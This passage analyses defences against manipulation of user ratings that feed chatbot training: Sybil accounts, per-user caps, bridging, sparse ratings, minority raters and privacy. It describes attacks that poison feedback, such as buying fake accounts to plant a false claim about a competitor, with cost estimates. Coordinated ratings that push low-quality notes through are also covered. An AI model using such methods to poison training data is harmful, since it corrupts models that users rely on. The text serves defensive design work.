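Per-user limits rely on each person having only one account. Someone who controls many accounts, called Sybil accounts, can get around a cap by spreading ratings across them, and can control a median by outnumbering the honest raters. Allouah and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

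The main defence is to make accounts hard to obtain. Twitter's pilot of Community Notes required a verified phone number from a trusted American carrier, two-factor authentication, and no rule violations in the past year.

If each account costs $20 and can submit at most 5 ratings, 200 ratings cost $800 and 100,000 ratings cost $400,000. A cap could therefore deter someone from trying to change a chatbot's general behaviour, but an attacker may be willing to pay $800 to plant a false claim about a competitor.

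Providers can also give unproven accounts less weight. In an extended version of the method by Allouah and colleagues, accounts with a combined voting weight of W can move a score by at most W · L. If verified accounts have a weight of 1 and new ones 0.01, a thousand new accounts have the same maximum influence as ten verified ones.

Bridging makes it harder to manipulate results with fake accounts, because accounts that always vote together appear to share a viewpoint. But Selvam and colleagues found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. X has since added countermeasures.

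### Prompts with only one rater

In a chatbot's logs, most responses have at most one rating, which is too few for a useful median. Ratings were also sparse in the Community Notes pilot, even though many people could rate the same note. The median note had four ratings. Wojcik and colleagues excluded notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, which left fewer than half of the notes and raters.

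The median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues combines users' preferences instead of their ratings of a particular response, so no two users have to rate the same prompt. But it needs enough comparisons from each user to estimate that person's preferences, and it works with general features such as humour. A false claim about one company would affect the result only if those features captured it.

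A developer could also group similar prompts and take a median within each group. Broad groups would mix unrelated questions, while narrow ones would leave obscure subjects with a single rater again. The regularised median nearly ignores a lone rating, which limits the harm a malicious one can do but also loses honest feedback on rare subjects.

The most direct solution is to collect more ratings. Before training on a response that only one user has liked, a developer could show it to several paid annotators or other users. Developers can afford to do this for a sample of responses, but probably not for all of them. It also exposes the user's conversation to other people. Non-experts may also fail to recognise a plausible lie about an obscure topic.

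### Unusual raters and minority views

In the opening example, the median removed the effect of two attackers who scored an answer 0. It would also remove the effect of two blind users who scored it 0 because their screen-reading software couldn't read a table in the answer.

Filters based on agreement with the majority can exclude many people. In the Community Notes pilot, raters had to match a note's provisional label at least 66% of the time, and people who wrote notes had to meet further standards. These filters removed about half of the raters. Goyal and colleagues' weighting method discounts people gradually instead of excluding them, and it allows for differences in political viewpoint. But users who differ from the majority in other ways, such as language or disability, could still look like unreliable raters.

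Bridging protects a political minority better than a simple majority vote does, because a note needs support from both sides. But with only a single number for each user's viewpoint, bridging protects groups only if they differ on what that number measures.

A developer could instead protect whichever group is worst off, as MaxMin-RLHF does. But a rule that gives extra weight to a small, unhappy group also helps attackers who can pose as one.

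Personalisation avoids part of this conflict. If a user's ratings change only the answers that user gets, a blind user can have answers without tables, and an attacker can mislead only themselves. Personalisation doesn't help users who want the default to change for everyone, and it can harm people who reward bad advice, as simulated users did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

### Privacy

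To limit each user's influence, a provider has to know which ratings came from the same person, at least for a while. Bridging also requires an estimate of each person's viewpoint, which may reveal their politics. X publishes its code and the ratings after 48 hours, so anyone can calculate these estimates. This let outside researchers study the system, but a chatbot provider couldn't publish ratings of private conversations in the same way.

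A provider that identified users by pseudonyms and deleted the pseudonyms after each training run could still cap each user's ratings in that run, but it could not build up a record of each user's reliability.

Limits on influence can also improve privacy. Allouah and colleagues show that adding random noise to the final scores, in proportion to L, provides differential privacy, a guarantee that the results reveal little about any one person's votes. If one user can change a score by at most 0.01, a little noise is enough to hide whether that user voted at all. The guarantee covers the scores a provider releases or trains on, but the provider still holds the original ratings and has to protect them by other means.
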